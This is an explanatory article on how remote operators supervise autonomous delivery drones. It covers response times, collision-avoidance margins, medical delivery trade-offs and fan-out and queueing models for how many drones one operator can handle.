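# Human supervision of autonomous delivery drones: operator interfaces, situation awareness and time pressure

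## How delivery drones fly and what the remote operator does

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a meal, a prescription or a parcel from a shop or warehouse to a customer a few miles away. Computers fly the drone, while a remote operator on the ground watches many flights at once and must step in when something goes wrong. US aviation law calls the operator the remote pilot in command, although the job involves less flying than that title suggests. The operator may have no joystick and may be in a different time zone from the aircraft. Most flights are beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning that nobody responsible for the drone can see it directly.

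Zipline passed two million commercial drone deliveries in January 2026, according to DroneXL's *Drone Delivery in 2026* (2026), a guide from a drone news site. Its rival Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, claims more than a million, according to DroneXL's *Wing* (2026). Both fly for Walmart, which counted over 400,000 drone deliveries in the 89 days to 30 April 2026, or about 4,500 a day. Amazon plans to reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026). Uber Eats started drone deliveries in Texas in November, and its target is a million a day by 2029, according to Holt's *Uber Eats starts drone deliveries in Texas* (2026). At volumes close to that, how many people the companies must hire depends largely on how many drones one person can watch.

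### One delivery, from order to landing

A delivery drone waits for orders at a launch site, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a hub and the drone company Wing calls a nest. Nests are in places like shopping-centre car parks. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026), which covers Houston, describes nests that each hold up to 24 aircraft, deliver up to about six miles away and make at most 400 deliveries a day. Between six and seven in the morning, before the first orders, the aircraft make test flights below eight feet.

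When the order arrives, software plans the route. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), a nationwide review of drone delivery, reports that every company uses such software to avoid flying over the same houses repeatedly and to keep paths clear of other aircraft. The operator normally has nothing to do at this point. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, the company's own account of its control rooms, Blanks writes that individual flights at Wing need no human interaction.

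The planned route then goes to a traffic-management service (UTM, for "unmanned traffic management"), through which the companies' computers exchange their intended flights and shift any path that would clash with another. Wing and the food-delivery company Flytrex flew about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace around two Texas suburbs in January and February 2026. Flytrex's press release, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), reports that the service separated every planned path without staff at either company having to call the other. This result covers only planned paths. If a gust pushes a drone off its path, or it has to turn back, it must be kept apart from other drones in flight, which engineers call tactical deconfliction. In August 2026, Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* described one tool for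 this as still in development and called current traffic relatively low-density.

Staff load the bag, or the drone collects it from an automatic loader at the store. The drone then climbs to between 150 and 375 feet (roughly 45 to 115 metres) and follows its route. It checks its own condition and reports it over the command link, the radio connection that also carries any instructions from the operator. The operator monitors flight progress, the weather, other air traffic and the overall state of the system, and responds to alerts. No one at Wing sees live video from the drone.

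At the house the drone hovers and lowers the food, which the FAA expects to take 30 to 90 seconds. Wing's aircraft hovers at about 23 feet and lowers the package on a tether. Zipline's stays at about 300 feet and sends down a small tethered vehicle. In Tech Brew's *Delivering Starbucks and Dairy Queen via drone* (2021), Flytrex's chief executive said its drones hover at up to 80 feet and deliver by wire. Amazon's 83-pound MK30 has no tether and drops the parcel from 13 feet, according to DroneXL. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Amazon's parcels fell straight into a customer's backyard pool in Richmond, Texas, in August 2026. An operator who saw only positions and battery levels could easily have thought that delivery had succeeded.

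The drone then flies home, lands and recharges. If it settles badly on its charging pad, Wing's operator can't fix that remotely, so a ground worker goes to move it.

### Other aircraft, lost links and forced landings

Traffic management covers the drones whose companies take part in it. To stay clear of other aircraft, such as medical helicopters and crop dusters, a drone depends on detect and avoid (DAA), a combination of sensors, software and procedures. One common input is ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which many crewed aircraft report their position. A receiver picks up the broadcasts, and the operator sees the aircraft on a traffic map.

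The map doesn't show every crewed aircraft, because some carry no transmitter. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), issued to Wing, requires the company to monitor an ADS-B receiver but forbids its drones to transmit ADS-B signals, so a helicopter pilot's ADS-B display won't warn the pilot of one nearby. The drone's side has the duty to give way to crewed aircraft.

Companies used to rely on visual observers on the ground to scan the sky and warn the pilot. Zipline had flown 750,000 deliveries by the time the FAA allowed it to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) without observers, Daleo reported in *FLYING*. Without them, nearly everything the operator knows about nearby air traffic comes through a screen.

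Software makes the first response to most contingencies, the industry's term for abnormal events that force a change of plan. Under the FAA's waiver, a Wing drone that loses its command link must fly a predetermined route to regain it, and if that fails, it follows a procedure the company has fixed in advance. The operator cannot intervene during this time because no instructions reach the drone. The control station must also have automatic emergency actions ready, such as returning home, descending or holding position. Australia's regulator, CASA, tells residents in *Drone delivery services* that a drone with a problem will similarly land slowly by itself, with strobe lights flashing, and that the company will send a crew to collect it.

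### The job in 2026

In October 2026 *MIT Technology Review* profiled Trevor Wischnewsky, who supervises Flytrex drones over the Dallas suburbs. Wischnewsky watches up to 10 drones at the busiest times, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The six-rotor drones serve homes and businesses within three miles. Wischnewsky follows each delivery from an operations centre, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors, and coordinates with the drones that Zipline, Amazon and Wing fly over the same area.

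Flytrex hires people who already know aviation. Wischnewsky held an FAA drone pilot's certificate and was training as a commercial pilot and flight instructor when applying. The company then gives its operators an FAA-approved course lasting several weeks so that they can take over a drone if they must. Weather is the most common hazard. Wischnewsky recalled one flight when the wind picked up seconds after take-off and the operator brought the drone back safely.

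Wing's pilots, by contrast, sit in central offices and may handle flights in Virginia or Texas on the same shift. Blanks compares these rooms to an air traffic control centre, as Zipline did with its own. Before launching its current aircraft, Zipline had about a dozen people, most of them remote pilots, monitoring sites in Utah and Arkansas from one room, and it planned to give every major metropolitan area a designated controller there. The rooms are similar, but the jobs differ because an air traffic controller talks to pilots who each look after one aircraft, while a delivery operator deals only with software.

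### In the loop, on the loop, and how many at once

With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to decide, so a drone that meets bad weather hovers until the operator picks an alternative. With a human on the loop, the drone starts to divert by itself and the operator may overrule it. In *The unseen hand*, an article for *Flight Safety Australia*, Marchbank adds a third arrangement, human out of the loop, in which the drone flies without intervention and reports back only after the job.

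Companies use these terms loosely. One drone maker told Aerospace America that a single pilot, whom it compared to a controller in a tower, could oversee up to 10 of its self-flying drones, and it called this having a "human in the loop". By the definitions above, that pilot is on the loop, as are the operators in nearly all commercial drone delivery. The distinction matters most when the operator isn't paying attention, because a drone stops without the attention of an operator in the loop but continues without that of an operator on the loop, even if it is making a mistake.

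Engineers write 1:N for one operator supervising N drones, and m:N for a team of m operators sharing N drones, so that a colleague can take over some drones when one operator is busy. In commercial service, N has grown quickly. In 2019 Flytrex had one operator for each drone. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, expected one person to manage a dozen eventually, but thought a human would have to pay attention throughout every flight for at least a decade, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). Seven years later, each Flytrex operator supervises 10 drones. It is doubtful that someone supervising 10 drones pays attention throughout every flight in the sense Bash meant.

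The delivery company Manna describes one operator supervising up to 20 drones, according to Sacra's *BVLOS Enables Scalable Drone Delivery*. Wing (2024) announced that Australian authorities would let a single pilot oversee up to 50 drones in the air at once, more than three times its previous limit there. The FAA's waiver to Wing allows up to 100, but it bars the company from carrying other people's goods for pay on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). It also requires enough visual observers to watch the airspace for two miles around each drone. The 100-drone limit therefore shows what the FAA will allow in tests and demonstrations, not in commercial delivery.

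All of these figures are upper limits, so they are a poor guide to typical operations. Regulators set them case by case, and experiments, including one by Oregon State University and Wing, have studied how people cope near them. Approved capacity also far exceeds actual flying. The FAA has authorised up to 368 Wing nests in five metropolitan areas, or about 8,800 drones at 24 per nest. In May 2026, Wing and Zipline together were flying drones from 66 Walmart stores.

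A rough calculation shows how the number of drones per operator affects staffing. If Houston's 75 nests at full build-out each sent out 400 flights over a 15-hour day, and each flight lasted ten minutes, about 330 drones would be in the air on average. Supervising them would take 34 operators at 10 drones each, or seven at 50 drones each, with more needed at mealtimes.

### What the operator has to know, and when

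Stepping in usefully requires more than a free hand. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness (SA) for what a person knows about a changing situation, and the standard scheme, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. A helicopter near a delivery route shows how they differ:

- Level 1 is perceiving what matters. The operator notices a new symbol on the traffic map, low and moving south.
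- Level 2 is understanding it. The helicopter is descending towards a hospital, and one drone's route crosses its path.
- Level 3 is anticipating what comes next. In about a minute the drone will be hovering over a garden right under the approach, so it had better turn back now.

An operator can have the first level of situation awareness and lack the others. Someone who sees the helicopter's symbol but doesn't connect it with a particular drone will do nothing about it. Supervising many drones makes that connection harder, because the operator hasn't been following the affected flight. The remote operator also lacks cues that an airline pilot gets without trying. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, points out in Marchbank's article that a remote pilot can't feel turbulence or smell smoke, and may not know that the aircraft is flying through hail.

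The job is hard mainly because the operator is needed rarely, at short notice, and for the events that the software handles worst. Engineers automate the problems they can foresee and leave the rest to the operator. In 2019, Bash described these remaining cases as "a really long tail of really weird situations", including air-traffic emergencies and volcanic eruptions. Some are less strange, such as the gust after take-off in Dallas, which was ordinary weather. Better software might well handle such cases, but the operator would then be left with even stranger ones.

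Some invented but not absurd numbers show how rarely an operator might need to intervene. Suppose one flight in a thousand needs human help, each flight lasts ten minutes, and an operator always has 10 drones in the air. The operator then supervises 480 flights in an eight-hour shift and intervenes about once every two shifts. With 50 drones, there are two or three interventions per shift. If better software made interventions a hundred times rarer, the operator with 10 drones would wait on average 208 shifts, most of a working year, between interventions.

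Hobbs thinks that people monitor automation poorly when little is happening, and that a sudden emergency after hours of routine can startle them. Hobbs works mainly on larger uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with airliners, so this may not fully apply to operators whose drones make several deliveries every few minutes. A bigger fleet keeps the operator busy and in practice, but it also makes it more likely that two drones will need help in the same minute.

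## How much time the operator has and which commands can still help

An operator can help a drone only between the moment a problem appears on the screen and the last moment a command could still change the outcome. In that time the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and enter a command. The radio link then has to carry the command, and the drone has to move. If these steps take longer than the time available, even a skilled operator can't change the outcome.

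### How long people take to respond

The best measurements of response time come from NASA simulations with pilots of large drones. NASA (2016) divided a pilot's response into steps, from the alert, through the call to air traffic control and the first change of course, to the completed manoeuvre. Later NASA studies mostly report only the time from the alert to the first command sent to the aircraft. This combines noticing, understanding, deciding and commanding, so it doesn't show how long each took.

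Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, had 15 active-duty pilots fly one, three and five simulated MQ-9 Reapers while also carrying out surveillance tasks. The pilots sent their first command an average of 12 seconds after an alert with one aircraft, and about 15 seconds with three or five. Urgency made a bigger difference, as pilots took 18 seconds to respond to a yellow caution, which left time to call a controller, and 10 seconds to respond to a red warning. When two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots took 30 seconds to respond for the one they weren't already looking at. Models of operator capacity are designed to predict this kind of queueing delay. Pilots lost the required separation in three of 265 conflicts, only one of them because of a late response.

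In another NASA simulation, pilots took about 17 seconds to respond to cautions. NASA (2020) tested sensors that detect other aircraft only 1.5 to 3 nautical miles away, and its pilots responded in about 10 seconds to cautions and 7 seconds to warnings. They were probably faster partly because they often couldn't wait for a controller's approval before acting.

All these pilots had an alarm to respond to. Without one, noticing a problem can take far longer than the rest of the response. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports the Oregon State University and Wing study, in which six Wing pilots supervised simulated deliveries for an hour at a time. Near the end of each hour, an experimenter changed a text weather report to show high winds or low cloud, and the pilots should then have paused operations. They knew roughly when an update was due, but a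 few hadn't paused when the researchers questioned them more than two minutes after the change, or when they asked again almost six minutes after it. The text report replaced Wing's usual weather tools, so working operators may do better.

### A helicopter two miles away

An invented example shows how these times add up. It rests on the following assumptions:

- A helicopter at 120 knots (62 m/s) and a drone at 30 m/s fly straight at each other at the same height, so they close at about 92 m/s.
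- The alert comes at 2 nautical miles (3.7 km), 40 seconds before they meet.
- The operator takes 15 seconds to notice, 10 to understand, and 5 to decide and command. The link takes 2 seconds.
- The drone avoids the helicopter by descending 60 metres at 5 m/s, which takes 12 seconds.

The margin is the distance divided by the closing speed, minus the time that the operator, the link and the manoeuvre need. Here the helicopter arrives in 40 seconds, and the operator and the link take 32 of them. That leaves 8 seconds for a 12-second descent, a margin of about −4 seconds, so the drone is only about 40 metres lower when the helicopter arrives. That would be a near miss if the heights on the screen were right and the drone had been high enough to descend.

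| What changes | Time available | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 s | 44 s | −4 s |
| Alert comes at 3 nautical miles | 61 s | 44 s | +17 s |
| Operator responds in 18 s, as to a caution | 40 s | 32 s | +8 s |
| Operator responds in 10 s, as to a warning | 40 s | 24 s | +16 s |
| Drone descends by itself at the alert | 40 s | 12 s | +28 s |
| Camera detects the helicopter at 700 m and the drone descends by itself | 8 s | 12 s | −4 s |

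Small changes in the assumptions could change this result. An alert at 2.2 nautical miles would be just early enough. The assumed response time of 30 seconds is slow for an operator with an alarm and only one problem to handle, although Monk's pilots took that long to respond to the second of two simultaneous conflicts. An attentive operator would probably respond in time, but one who was busy or whose attention had drifted after hours of routine might not.

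The camera case matters because some crewed aircraft don't broadcast their position. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera-based system that reliably detects an approaching aircraft at about 163 times its width, measured diagonally across its front. For the two intruder drones in its tests, that left 13 to 14 seconds head-on. A Bell 407 helicopter measures 4.27 metres, so the system would detect it at about 700 metres, leaving under 8 seconds at the closing speed in the example. No operator could respond in that time, and even an automatic descent would be too slow, so the drone would need a quicker manoeuvre, such as a sharp turn.

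### Link delay and lost link

Two seconds is a generous allowance for delay on a healthy link. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems' Use of Command and Control (C2) Link Relay*, AURA Network Systems sent voice signals between a pilot station and a drone in North Dakota over its own licensed radio band. The signals took an average of 152 milliseconds to go up and 170 to come down, against an industry limit of 198. Both delays count because the operator's picture is already slightly old when it arrives. Together they add about a third of a second, during which the helicopter and the drone in the example get 30 metres closer. Other networks may be slower.

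Even so, reducing link delay is rarely the best way to save time. ASSURE, a university research group that works for the FAA, used simulations to find what keeps a drone clear of other aircraft (*A18 Final Report*, 2021). The time taken to start a manoeuvre and the drone's speed both had strong effects. Of the detection system's properties, range and field of view mattered most, ahead of delay and update rate.

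A command that was safe when the pilot sent it may no longer be safe if it arrives late. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) proposes an onboard computer with a table of how long the drone can wait for its pilot in each situation. The computer adjusts a late command to the new situation, keeping as close to the pilot's intention as it can. In simulation, waiting this way caused no near mid-air collisions.

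When the link fails completely, extra time doesn't help, because the drone follows its preset procedure and its last known position soon goes out of date. The operator can still stop other launches, warn people by telephone and prepare for the link to come back. In *UI for Remote Operation of Drones*, Holmqvist and Olsson (2024) describe a prototype they built for the Swedish Sea Rescue Society. While the drone is disconnected, the screen shows that it has entered its fail-safe mode and lists suggested actions for when it reconnects, and the operator agrees to one.

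### What each command does to the fleet

A delivery operator mostly chooses among a few ready-made commands. Control stations differ, and not every one need offer all four of these:

- Pausing launches keeps new drones on the ground but doesn't move those already in the air. It is the least harmful command, since it mainly delays orders, but it can't help a drone in a helicopter's path.
- Returning brings a drone back to its launch site. This uses battery and can take the drone through the weather or traffic that caused the problem. If a whole fleet turns back at once, the drones leave the paths that the traffic-management service had separated and converge on the same few sites.
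- Holding stops a drone where it is. It gives the operator time to think, but the battery drains and the drone may be hovering exactly where the helicopter is going.
- Landing now gets a drone out of the sky fastest and moves the danger to the ground, where there may be a road, a pond or a child. Used on a whole fleet, it would scatter drones across a suburb for crews to collect.

Pausing launches helps most when done early. In the busiest condition of Adams and colleagues' experiment, an average of 76 simulated drones were in the air. If each flight lasted ten minutes, about eight drones would take off every minute, so an operator who noticed the wind six minutes late would have sent more than 40 extra drones into it.

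An operator can also combine commands. In the helicopter example, a drone that stopped instantly when the command arrived would no longer be flying towards the helicopter. The helicopter would then take about 12 seconds to reach it instead of 8, which is just enough time for the 60-metre descent. A real drone needs some distance to brake, so this is the best case.

### Acting after consent or unless vetoed

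*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work like this into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For instance, a traffic map gathers aircraft positions automatically but may leave the operator to work out which ones matter.

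They described a scale of ten levels for choosing and carrying out actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The most important boundary for drone supervision is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action and carries it out if they don't, which is a form of management by exception. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

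An operator is "in the loop" when the drone needs consent before it acts. With a veto, the operator is "on the loop", and the drone goes ahead unless the operator objects. In the helicopter example, the software could wait up to 28 seconds for an objection and still finish the descent. If the operator was on the telephone and didn't respond, it could then descend, whereas a drone that needed consent would keep waiting.

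The case for consent is that software is sometimes wrong. A false alarm then takes only a few seconds of the operator's attention, whereas under a veto it diverts a drone unless the operator recognises the error in time. A faulty sensor or weather feed could divert dozens. Consent can also be quick if the software has the manoeuvre ready for approval. The pilots in Monk and colleagues' study asked for this, and earlier research had found that it speeds up responses. About 70% of the pilots would also have accepted fully automatic avoidance for threats that needed immediate action.

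A drone's level of autonomy should therefore vary with the problem and the time left. The drone can ask for consent while there is time and act by itself when time runs out. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes an emergency-response system that does roughly this when the battery is low, first alerting the operator and eventually starting the return flight by itself.

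The fastest average response in the NASA studies was about 7 seconds. With a short link delay and a 12-second descent, a person needs at least 20 seconds or so to move a drone out of the way. This gives a rough way to sort contingencies:

| Time before harm | Typical contingency | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | A helicopter that only a camera can detect, a failed motor, a gust close to the ground | Nothing in time, so the drone must act by itself |
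| 20 seconds to a minute | A helicopter on the traffic map | Act, if there is an alarm and no other problem, with an automatic manoeuvre as backup |
| Several minutes | An approaching storm, a battery draining too fast, a newly closed airspace | Pause launches, bring drones back or change the plan |
| Any, with the link lost | A drone on its fail-safe route | Nothing for that drone, but the operator can protect the others |

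Operators are most useful in the contingencies that take minutes, although the weather test suggests that they can miss even those without an alarm.

### When turning back can cost a life

A drone carrying lunch can turn back at the slightest doubt, but needless caution can be fatal when the cargo is a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm. The chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation and defibrillation, according to *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

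In a first Swedish trial in real emergencies, drones delivered defibrillators for 11 of 12 eligible alerts and arrived before the first responders 64% of the time, according to *New frontiers for unmanned aerial vehicles in planetary health research*. *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, larger trial in which an emergency call automatically alerted a drone pilot. The pilot got spoken approval from air traffic control, watched the drone fly itself and chose where to winch down the defibrillator.

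The drones took off for only 72 of 211 suspected cardiac arrests. Of the 139 flights cancelled before takeoff, 26% were cancelled because of bad weather and 22% because air traffic control was closed. The rest were cancelled by the dispatch centre or because of no-delivery zones, technical problems or darkness. Dispatchers called off another 11 drones in flight after deciding that the patient hadn't had a cardiac arrest. In all, no drone delivered in 153 cases, and in 44 of these ambulance crews treated a real cardiac arrest. Many of the cancellations were surely right, since these drones couldn't fly in rain or strong wind, but the restrictions can also leave patients in cardiac arrest without a delivery.

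The drone arrived before the ambulance in 37 of 55 comparable cases, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. Eighteen of the 37 patients had a cardiac arrest that crews treated. Bystanders attached the drone's defibrillator to six of these 18. Two of the six received a shock, and one of them survived for at least 30 days.

Schierbeck, Svensson and Claesson (2022), in *Use of a Drone-Delivered Automated External Defibrillator*, reported the timings of one rescue from this trial. Air traffic control approved the flight in 20 seconds, the drone took off 83 seconds after dispatch, and the defibrillator reached the ground at 3 minutes 19 seconds. A passing doctor gave the first shock 44 seconds before the ambulance crew reached the patient. If the pilot had held the drone for a minute to let a helicopter pass, the crew would have reached the patient before the first shock. The patient recovered,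 though the doctor's prompt chest compressions may have mattered more than the drone.

By a rough calculation, continuing such a flight would save lives on average only if the chance of colliding with a helicopter were below about 1 in 290. This assumes that each take-off has a 1 in 72 chance of saving a life, based on the trial's one survivor, and that a collision would kill four people. The true limit should be stricter, because one survivor is very little evidence and that patient might have lived anyway. The choice of command also matters, because a 20-second hold would use up about a tenth of the drone's median lead, while a return would lose all of it.

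The time a drone saves can also be lost after it arrives. In *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response*, a simulation in which each bystander was alone, the drone took off 2 minutes 18 seconds after the emergency call, and the first shock came 4 minutes 35 seconds after the drone arrived. Dispatchers can shorten the delay after arrival by telling callers to fetch the defibrillator. In *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators*, Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2026) studied Swedish cases in which the drone came first and a bystander gave resuscitation. After dispatchers received training and a live map of the drone, the share of callers they sent to fetch the defibrillator rose from 32% to 58%. Bystanders attached it in 50% of cases, up from 27%, but only two patients received a shock in each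 period. Li and colleagues point out that no study has yet shown that defibrillator drones improve survival overall.

Blood deliveries usually allow more time. Emergency patients need blood within 60 minutes, according to *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood*. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use* reports that Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) studied 12,733 drone deliveries in Rwanda, which took 49.6 minutes on average, including preparation, compared with a median of 120 minutes by road. They also found that 67% fewer units of blood expired. Analyses with the health ministry attribute a 51% fall in hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth to the drones, but *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* says this figure still needs independent confirmation.

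On those averages, a blood drone could hold for about ten minutes and still arrive within the hour. If it turned back, blood sent by car would usually arrive too late. The consequences of turning back depend heavily on the destination, because drones saved as little as 3 minutes at some Rwandan facilities and as much as 211 at others. To judge them, an operator would need to know which hospital had ordered the blood and whether a patient was already bleeding.

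## How many drones one person can handle: the models

An operator who is busy with one drone can't help another, which is why Monk's pilots took 30 seconds to respond to the second of two simultaneous conflicts. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built models that use this limit to estimate how many drones one person can handle. The estimates differ widely, mostly because the models describe different jobs.

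### Neglect time and interaction time

The oldest of these models comes from work on ground robots and appears in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003). It uses three measures. Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to restore that performance. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage at once.

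Suppose a robot works acceptably for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. In those nine minutes the user can attend to three other robots, after which the first needs help again. The user can therefore manage four. In general:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) presents this as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. A user at that limit would have no free time. The paper gives a similar test for mixed teams: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the user to attend to all the others.

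In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots each. Average fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at obstacles and 5.1 for robots that planned a way round them. With fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1. The screen and controls were the same throughout, and the effort per interaction, which the researchers calculated from the other figures, stayed roughly constant. This supports the formula and shows that fan-out depends on the surroundings as much as on the person, so a drone-to-operator ratio that works on a clear day may fail in bad weather.

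In the same experiments, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but the results were much too long. Real users stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get out of it. The researchers switched to activity time, the time from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

Designers still use the formula. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied it to simulated drones that inspect buildings while an operator watches a three-dimensional miniature of the site through a headset. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. (They divided activity time by interaction time, so there is no "+ 1".) Six professional pilots then kept track of five to ten drones, but with more drones they mostly waited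 for something to go wrong. The match with the calculated fan-out is encouraging, but the study compared only fleets of 5, 10 and 15, so it couldn't have located the limit precisely.

Ten of those drones would keep the operator busy 94% of the time. Studies of supervisors have found that performance gets markedly worse above about 70%, which would limit the operator to seven drones here. To set a safe ratio from fan-out, a company would therefore need to measure activity and interaction times with its own operators in difficult conditions, define minimum performance in terms of safety, and decide how much spare time to leave.

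### Adding the time a drone waits

The basic formula leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. In the first, the operator knows about the problem but is busy with another drone. In the second, the operator hasn't noticed the problem, which they call a loss of situation awareness. The formula becomes:

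fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They measured the delays with 12 people, most with some piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated military drones on missions to attack targets. Solving a problem took 82 seconds on average. A drone waited 35 seconds when it had to queue behind another, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

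The effect on capacity is easiest to see with a worked case. Assume a neglect time of 15 minutes, which is an invented figure, and use the averages from the experiment:

| Delays included | Time per problem | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 s | 12.0 |
| Queueing | 117 s | 8.7 |
| Queueing, plus lost awareness for one problem in four | 182 s | 5.9 |
| Queueing, plus lost awareness for every problem | 380 s | 3.4 |

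The last row is too pessimistic because the researchers timed delays only when they occurred, and operators don't overlook every problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's own calculations, waiting reduced capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Most delivery drones fly under the same veto arrangement, also called management by exception. This version left operators less to do, but they still overlooked problems that the software didn't handle. A less automated version, which recommended changes to the schedule, backfired when the workload was high, as operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

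With only three people using each version, these percentages are rough. The method is also circular, and more participants wouldn't fix that. The formula uses delays measured while people supervised four drones to predict how many more than four a person could supervise. With 12 drones, the queues would surely be longer. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit.

To use this version, a delivery company would have to measure how often its operators overlook a problem and for how long. Normal flight records won't show this reliably, since a problem that nobody noticed may leave no trace. The company would have to plant problems in a simulation, as Adams and colleagues did with their weather report.

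### When drones need help only by exception

Both formulas describe a robot that regularly needs new instructions, but a delivery drone can complete thousands of flights without any. Its performance also doesn't gradually decline when nobody is watching it.

Suppose each drone has one problem every five flight hours, and each problem takes two minutes to handle. The neglect time is then 300 minutes and the fan-out is 151. If instead one ten-minute flight in a thousand needs help, as assumed earlier, the neglect time is 10,000 minutes and the fan-out is 5,001. The arithmetic is correct, but no one proposes to give one operator that many drones.

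The formula assumes that each problem starts just as the last one ends. Real problems come at random, so an operator with 151 drones would sometimes have nothing to do and at other times have several drones in trouble. A robot that had to wait in the maze only lost time, but a drone in a helicopter's path may need help immediately. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a similar warning about robot arms that occasionally need a person's help. One person supervising ten of them would be busy for only 9 to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but those averages don't limit how many arms may need help at once or how long one may wait.

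### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can describe one operator handling problems from several drones. In its simplest useful model, called M/M/1, problems arrive at random and independently of each other, and the operator handles them in order of arrival. Handling times vary around an average, with most problems handled quickly and a few taking much longer. If the average is two minutes, half the problems take less than about 1.4 minutes and one in seven takes more than four.

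The first step is to find what share of the time the operator is busy. With 50 drones and 0.2 problems per drone per flight hour, there are 10 problems an hour. At two minutes each they take 20 minutes, so the operator is busy a third of the time. The average wait before the operator starts on a problem is:

mean wait = mean handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

For 50 drones that is 2 × (1/3) / (2/3), or one minute. Larger fleets do much worse:

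| Drones | Operator busy | Mean wait | Problems that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 9 seconds | under 1% |
| 50 | 33% | 1 minute | 6% |
| 100 | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 120 | 80% | 8 minutes | 49% |
| 140 | 93% | 28 minutes | 79% |

Doubling the fleet from 50 to 100 drones quadruples the wait, and adding another 20 doubles it. At 150 drones the operator would have to work without a pause, and the queue would grow without limit. The 70% rule would limit the fleet to 105 drones, where the average wait is already almost five minutes.

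The average also doesn't show the cases that matter most. With 50 drones, Wing's limit in Australia, about one problem in four waits more than a minute. Even with 10, as at Flytrex, one problem in 15 arrives while the operator is busy with another. If that problem is a helicopter 40 seconds away, the operator may respond too late.

An operator can leave a minor problem to deal with an urgent one. If one problem in ten is urgent and the operator always switches to it immediately, the urgent problems in a fleet of 100 wait nine seconds on average, as if the fleet had 10 drones. This assumes that the operator recognises the urgent problem at once and loses no time in returning to the minor one.

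In this model, workload depends only on the number of drones multiplied by the problem rate per drone, so 100 drones create as much work as 50 drones with twice the rate. This supports the argument that the number hardly matters once autonomy is reliable. The rate of 0.2 problems per flight hour is deliberately high, equal to one problem in every 30 ten-minute flights. At one in every thousand flights, an operator with 100 drones would be busy 2% of the time, and the average wait would be about two seconds. But the model counts the wait only from when the operator knows about the problem. An operator who is idle 98% of the time may take a while to notice, and Cummings and Mitchell's four-minute delay would then matter far more than the queue.

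Operators can also reduce waiting times by sharing drones. If two operators each have 50 drones, a problem waits a minute on average, but this falls to 15 seconds if they share all 100 and whoever is free takes the next problem. This is the main mathematical argument for m:N operation, although an operator may need extra time to understand a drone that someone else was watching.

A queueing model can give the right number of operators only after someone decides what delay or risk is acceptable. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a queue with the same kind of random arrivals and handling times to model people remotely supervising automated cars as they join a motorway. It picks the smallest team that keeps the probability of having too few supervisors below a chosen tolerance. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in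 Freight Transport Operations* (2023) similarly finds that the best ratio of operators to remotely driven trucks depends on the longest queue or average delay a company will accept.

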